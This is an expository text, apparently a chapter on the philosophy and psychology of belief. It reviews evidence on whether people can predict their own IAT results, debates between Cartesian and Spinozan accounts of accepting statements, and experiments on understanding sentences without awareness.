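In *Awareness of Implicit Attitudes*, Hahn and colleagues (2014) explained the IAT to participants, asked them to predict their results for five pairs of social groups, and then gave them the five tests. Participants predicted the pattern of their own results surprisingly well. Someone who expected a strong preference on one test and almost none on another was usually right about which would be stronger.

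*Awareness of Implicit Attitudes Revisited* (Goedderz, Rahmani Azad and Hahn, 2024) combined 17 replications from Canada, the United States and Germany. People predicted their scores accurately in all 17. The average correlation between each person's predictions and scores, corrected for measurement error, was 0.56. It was higher in laboratories (0.61) than online (0.37), and higher for students than for the general public. Hahn ran or closely supervised all of these studies, so they are not independent confirmation, but Morris and Kurdi (2023) found accurate predictions for a wide range of other things.

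People can also predict their IAT results on topics where they have little reason to hide their views. In *Awareness and Calibration*, 104 people predicted their IAT results for baked goods. The average correlation between a participant's predictions and results was 0.41, and for half of the participants it was at least 0.59. This accuracy is hard to explain as participants finally admitting views they had always known they held.

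These findings are difficult to reconcile with the claim that implicit attitudes are inaccessible to consciousness, but participants may have predicted their attitudes accurately without being aware of them. Kurdi, Melnikoff and Morris, in *Awareness of Experimentally Created Implicit Attitudes*, point out that the early studies asked about familiar groups, which participants already knew a great deal about. Juliet knows what stereotypes people in her country grow up with, and she has read about the typical results of the race IAT. She could predict that she will show a preference for white faces, just as she might predict her cholesterol from her diet, without noticing any such preference in herself. Tests that use newly created attitudes can exclude this background knowledge.

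Two findings suggest that such knowledge is not the whole explanation. Morris and Kurdi found that people predicted their own results far better than outside observers could, and Goedderz and colleagues found that predictions reflected more than knowledge of how most people respond. But Juliet knows more about her own past than a stranger does, including the times a good essay surprised her. She may predict her results better than an observer because she has better evidence, not because she can observe her attitude directly. The man who refuses to lend his brother money might learn what he believes in the same indirect way.

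Even if people can notice their automatic reactions, they may not do so until asked. *Invisible Gorillas in the Mind* (2025) compares implicit attitudes to the gorilla in the famous experiment where people counting basketball passes fail to see someone in a gorilla suit walk through the game. According to this account, people start to report their implicit attitudes accurately when an experimenter tells them to attend to these. They also become more willing to admit bias, and their self-reports agree better with their test scores. Before that, they seem not to have been fully aware of the attitudes.

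This leaves implicit attitudes in much the same position as the men's response to the enlarged pupils in Hess's photographs. Stich thought that a question about the pupils led the men to form a new belief rather than recall an old one. Asking Juliet to attend to her reaction to a Black student's face might lead her to do either. If the reaction was already there and she only had to attend to it, she had conscious access to it. If she had to trigger the reaction and observe it, as an experimenter would, she was gathering evidence about herself.

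Some philosophers and psychologists have concluded that implicit and explicit attitudes should not be distinguished by whether people are aware of them. *Implicit attitudes and awareness* proposes that people can be aware of both kinds, but in different ways. *Implicit? What do you mean?*, a review of the psychological research, calls the idea of implicitness "delusive". Its criticism is persuasive because researchers have used the word "implicit" for tests that do not ask people directly, for reactions that people cannot control, and for attitudes of which they are unaware. An attitude that fits one of these descriptions need not fit the others.

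Participants could also predict their reactions without knowing whether their attitudes are beliefs, with propositions as their content. Juliet might correctly predict that she will be slower to sort Black faces with good words than with bad ones. Her prediction concerns the direction and strength of her evaluation. She could make it without knowing whether her slowness comes from the thought that Black people are less intelligent, from a vague unease, or from having seen certain words and faces together many times.

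## Whether statements are accepted automatically or understood without awareness

Someone who reads "Bob is not guilty" has to understand the whole sentence before its meaning can change her reaction to Bob. Some psychologists and philosophers think that understanding a claim already involves believing it, and that only disbelief takes a further step. The reader herself would probably say that she understands the sentence first and then decides whether to believe it. Other researchers have asked whether she could understand it without being aware of reading it. Both questions are about states whose contents are plainly propositions, so the answers would help show how far such states can be automatic or unconscious.

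### Two ways to label a library

In *Unbelieving the Unbelievable*, Gilbert, Krull and Malone (1990) traced the disagreement about belief to Descartes and Spinoza. On the Cartesian account, a person first understands an idea and then accepts or rejects it. On the Spinozan account, she accepts every idea while understanding it, and can reject it only afterwards, with some effort.

Gilbert and colleagues compared the mind to a library. A Cartesian librarian puts red tags on fiction and blue tags on nonfiction. A Spinozan librarian tags only the fiction. If both finish, they will classify the books the same way. But suppose a new novel arrives and someone calls the librarian away before she can read it. The Cartesian librarian will see that it has no tag and say she doesn't know what it is, while the Spinozan librarian will take it for nonfiction.

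To interrupt people in this way, the psychologists told 35 students that they were studying how people learn a language abroad. The students read sentences such as "A twyrin is a doctor", where the first noun was supposedly a Hopi word. After most sentences, the word "true" or "false" appeared. On some trials a tone sounded three-quarters of a second later, and the students had to press a button as fast as they could. At the end, the students had to say which sentences had been true.

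In another experiment, women watched videos of smiling men and learned whether each man's happiness was real or faked. The interruption was a tone that they had to classify as high or low. The table gives the percentage of sentences and faces that participants later classified correctly.

| | Labelled true | Labelled false |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences, no interruption | 55 | 55 |
| Sentences, interrupted | 58 | 35 |
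| Faces, no interruption | 60 | 65 |
| Faces, interrupted | 65 | 35 |

Interruption made people worse at remembering what was false, but not at remembering what was true, as the Spinozan account predicts. With the faces, learning that a smile was fake before seeing it rather than after made no detectable difference. Gilbert and colleagues took this as evidence that people cannot choose to be sceptical in advance. That conclusion needs more evidence, because the analysis covered only 18 women, each of whom saw one interrupted face of each kind.

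### Remembering and guessing

A student who has forgotten whether a sentence was true or false may guess. If interruption makes her forget more of the true/false labels, and she tends to guess "true" when unsure, her answers will seem to support the Spinozan view, whatever she believed when she read the sentences.

Suppose that a participant who is not interrupted remembers 40 per cent of the labels, whether true or false, and guesses "true" half the time when she doesn't remember. She will judge 70 per cent of each kind of sentence correctly. Now suppose that interruption halves her memory for both kinds of label, to 20 per cent, and that she guesses "true" five times in eight. She will still judge 70 per cent of the true sentences correctly (20 + 5/8 of 80), but only 50 per cent of the false ones (20 + 3/8 of 80). This is the pattern in the table, although she has forgotten true and false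 labels equally often.

Gilbert and colleagues had anticipated a version of this objection. When students mistook a new sentence for one they had seen, they called it false more often than true, so they did not seem to have a general habit of guessing "true". They also answered no more slowly about interrupted sentences, although one might expect them to be slower if they were less certain. But guessing about an unfamiliar sentence is different from guessing about one that a student remembers reading in a language lesson, where she can sensibly assume that most of what she read was correct. She may also answer quickly if she relies on that assumption.

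Street and Richardson (2015), in *Descartes Versus Spinoza*, objected that much of the evidence for a bias towards belief comes from experiments that force people to answer "true" or "false". Street and Kingstone (2016) found no such bias under distraction when people could say they were unsure. The students in the Hopi experiment had a "no information" button, but it was for sentences that had come without a label, so they had no way to say they had forgotten a label.

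Researchers at the University of Mannheim used a statistical model to separate memory for the labels "true" and "false" from guessing. When people studied trivia such as "Manama is the capital of Bahrain", interruption harmed their memory for both labels. With supposed Hopi words, the simple percentages again seemed to fit Spinoza's view, but the model showed that interruption had harmed memory only for the label "true". In both experiments, interrupted people guessed "true" more often.

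These results count heavily against the Spinozan explanation of the original data. They don't fit the Cartesian explanation perfectly either, since both kinds of label should have been disrupted in the Hopi version too. Perhaps people label whatever is useful to them. A student who learns that "A twyrin is a doctor" is true knows what a twyrin is, but if she learns that it is false, she still knows almost nothing about twyrins.

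### False statements that say something

Hasson, Simmons and Todorov (2005), in *Believe It or Not*, had already tested whether usefulness matters. They showed 20 students a series of faces, each with a statement about the person and a label. Some statements would be uninformative if false, such as "this person drinks tea for breakfast". Others would be informative if false, such as "this person owns a television", because hardly anyone lacks one. Interruption made students misremember false statements of the first kind as true, but not those of the second.

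Hasson and colleagues suggested that people who learn that George does not own a television can store a thought about what he is like, perhaps that he is bookish, instead of storing "George owns a television" with a tag marking it false. On this view, the Hopi experiment found a bias because its false sentences gave students no such alternative to store.

In a second experiment, 16 students read statements such as "this person thinks that things turn out for the best". They then had to decide as quickly as possible whether a string of letters was a word. If the string was "optimist", they took an average of 626 milliseconds when the statement was true, 721 when it was false, and 698 when they did not yet know whether it was true. If people initially represent every statement as true, the students should have been about as fast when they did not yet know as when they had read that it was true.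 Instead they were 72 milliseconds slower.

Mandelbaum (2013), in *Thinking is Believing*, defends the Spinozan account against the first of these experiments. He argues that nobody can tell whether a statement would be informative if false without first considering it, so a theory on which people suspend belief only in informative statements would require them to know in advance which statements those are. He also explains the result differently. A person without a television is surprising, so the students probably thought about her for longer and remembered her better.

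The explanation from surprise is plausible. The argument about seeing into the future is weaker, because Hasson and colleagues can say that people initially suspend belief in every statement, and that informativeness affects only how they store the falsehood afterwards. Surprise also does not explain why students were slower to recognise "optimist" when they did not know whether the statement was true. A Spinozan could say that the students believed it weakly, and that the label "true" strengthened their belief. But then the mind would have to represent confirmed claims differently from those it has merely understood, and Gilbert's Spinozan library has no way to mark that difference.

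### Knowing in advance that something is false

Mandelbaum's version of the theory is stronger than Gilbert's. He holds that human psychology makes it impossible to consider a proposition without believing it, whether it comes from another person or from one's own imagination. People can reject the belief only afterwards, which takes attention that a distracted person may not have.

His best evidence comes from experiments that did not require people to remember labels. Ross and colleagues asked people to tell real suicide notes from fakes and gave them invented scores. Those who received high scores still thought they were good at the task after the experimenters explained that the scores were arbitrary. Wegner and colleagues told people before they started that the scores would be false, and the scores still influenced how people rated themselves, which suggests that the effect is not only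 due to beliefs being hard to give up.

If people accept claims by default only because most claims are true, a warning should have let them suspend the habit. Mandelbaum concludes that acceptance works more like a reflex. But we would expect the same results if seeing "correct" 24 times makes people feel competent and that feeling affects how they rate themselves. A person can feel competent without ever believing that she got 24 answers right, much as the visitor on the glass walkway can feel in danger while believing she is safe.

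Mandelbaum also uses the theory to explain why negation is difficult. He claims that people process "Surgeons aren't butchers" by first processing "Surgeons are butchers". In a study by Hasson and Glucksberg, both sentences initially made people quicker to recognise the word "clumsy", and the negation took between half a second and a second to have its effect. This might help explain why "not guilty" weakens automatic attitudes without reversing them. But the word "butchers" could bring clumsiness to mind by association, even if nobody believed anything bad about surgeons.

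### Whether a thought that lasts a second is a belief

Most people who consider the sentence "Dogs are made out of paper" are sure that they do not believe it, even for an instant. Mandelbaum replies that people cannot observe their beliefs directly. On his view, they notice their considered judgment that dogs are not made out of paper. They also have the opposite belief, he says, but it is too weak and brief to affect much of what they do.

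Mandelbaum supports this with the example of Fred, who is slim but sees a beer gut whenever he looks down in the shower. Fred's friends assure him that he does not have one, and he sincerely agrees. Yet he buys baggy shirts, turns sideways at mirrors and hesitates over fried chicken. Mandelbaum thinks Fred believes that he has a beer gut, and believes it more strongly each time he has the thought.

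Fred's behaviour is a good reason to attribute the belief to him, but that behaviour lasts for months and includes what he buys and eats. The thought about paper dogs has no comparable effects. It could still count as a belief if it would guide action when nothing opposed it. We would then need evidence that the thought could guide action before the person rejects it, which is hard to get because that period is so short.

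Mandelbaum requires a belief to combine with desires and other beliefs, as he thinks implicit attitudes do. To show that automatically accepted claims can do this, he cites an experiment that Gilbert ran with other colleagues in *You can't not believe everything you read* (1993). Participants read reports of two crimes that scrolled across a screen, with true details in black and false ones in red. Half of them also had to watch a row of digits and press a button whenever a 5 appeared. Participants then recommended prison sentences of up to 20 years.

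The false details made the crimes sound either worse or more excusable. Participants who only read the reports recommended about 7 years when the false details were damning and 6 when they were mitigating, which was not a significant difference. Those who also watched the digits recommended 11 and 5 years, respectively. The false details also affected how dangerous and how likeable they found the criminals.

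This is better evidence of belief than a true-or-false test, because participants used the details to reach further conclusions. But they might have understood the details without accepting or rejecting them, forgotten which were red, and only then treated them as true. Either way, the details that affected the sentences were ones participants had failed to reject, and participants who had time to reject them were hardly influenced. So the experiment supports calling a falsehood a belief if the person hasn't rejected it, but gives little reason to call a thought a belief if the person rejects it within a second.

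Dispositionalists have a simpler reason not to call automatic acceptance belief. On Schwitzgebel's view, someone who briefly represents dogs as made of paper has almost none of the dispositions that go with believing it. For representationalists such as Mandelbaum, a very short-lived representation can be a belief, as long as it has the right role while it lasts. But if having the thought were enough for belief, no one could suppose for the sake of argument that Bob is guilty without also believing it.

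### Sentences that people do not know they have seen

All these participants consciously read the sentences. In *Reading and doing arithmetic nonconsciously*, Sklar and colleagues (2012) tested whether people can understand a phrase that they are not aware of seeing. They showed each phrase to one eye and hid it with a changing pattern shown to the other, as in Högden's experiments with pictures, then timed how long people took to become aware of the phrase. People became aware of phrases that made little sense, such as "I ironed coffee", sooner than phrases such as "I ironed clothes". Neither "ironed" nor "coffee" is odd by itself, so people seemed to have combined the meanings of the words before they were aware of them.

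In one experiment, researchers hid sums such as "9 − 3 − 4" from people's awareness. Afterwards people were quicker to read out the answer, 2, than other numbers. Moors and Hesselmann (2018) reanalysed these data in *A critical reexamination of doing arithmetic nonconsciously* and found only weak evidence that the sums had any effect, and no good evidence for the original claim that people could subtract unconsciously but not add.

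Rabagliati, Robertson and Carmel (2018), in *The importance of awareness for understanding language*, tried to reproduce the findings about phrases in ten studies with larger samples. They found no sign that participants understood hidden phrases or even hidden single words, so the studies do not show that consciousness is needed specifically for combining words. The method could detect some unconscious processing, since the length of a phrase and the familiarity of its alphabet affected how soon participants became aware of it. But this way of hiding words may suppress meaning altogether.

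In *Subliminal understanding of negation*, Armstrong and Dienes (2013) used very brief or faint words to give participants a hidden instruction to pick, or not to pick, a certain noun. Participants then chose between two nouns, and they followed the instruction more often than chance would predict, even when it contained "not". Stammers relies on such evidence when she argues that unconscious states can be sensitive to logic. An instruction is neither true nor false, but following one that contains "not" requires combining "not" with the noun. Still, following a two-word instruction with two options requires much less than understanding a sentence such as "Ibbonif is sincere if there is a blue square".

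### Showing that nobody was aware

Experiments like these depend on showing that participants did not see the words. One method is to ask participants what they saw and count them as unaware if they say they saw nothing or were only guessing. But people may say this when they have glimpsed a word and are not confident about it. Partial glimpses are a particular problem here, because someone who has consciously seen "not" and one letter of a noun may be able to work out the rest.

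Another method is to make participants choose which word was present and see whether they do better than chance. This guards against overcautious reports, but it may be too strict, since someone with blindsight can choose correctly without any conscious experience. It is also easy to misapply. Suppose each participant makes 20 choices between two words, and the experimenter keeps only those who get 10 or fewer right. Someone who sees enough to be right 60 per cent of the time will still score 10 or fewer about one time in four. The supposedly unaware group will then include some people who were partly aware, and the effects of their awareness may be mistaken for unconscious understanding. David Shanks's *Regressive research* (2017) discusses this problem, using the hidden sums as one example.

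Giving every participant a longer awareness test makes this mistake less likely. The experimenter can then check whether the hidden words have a larger effect than the participants' slight awareness of them would explain. The evidence that people can understand whole sentences unconsciously has not met this standard.

### Unconscious beliefs with consciously understood contents

Even if nobody can understand a hidden sentence, people may have many unconscious beliefs. The visitor's standing belief that steel holds up the glass walkway is one, although she had to understand a sign consciously to acquire it. If she later forgets the sign and can no longer recall the fact, the stored information could still affect whether she is willing to walk on similar structures. Whether that information would then be a belief depends on whether belief requires conscious access, not on how she learned it.

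The same is true of Juliet's automatic attitude to her Black students. She may once have heard and understood a racist claim, rejected it, and kept a representation of it that still influences her. The Spinozan account offers one explanation, but she might instead have believed the claim as a child and never completely given it up. Failures to understand hidden phrases also do not show that stored beliefs cannot combine unconsciously. A phrase hidden behind a changing pattern is a very weak signal, whereas a belief held for years may be easy for the mind to use, even when the person is not thinking about it.
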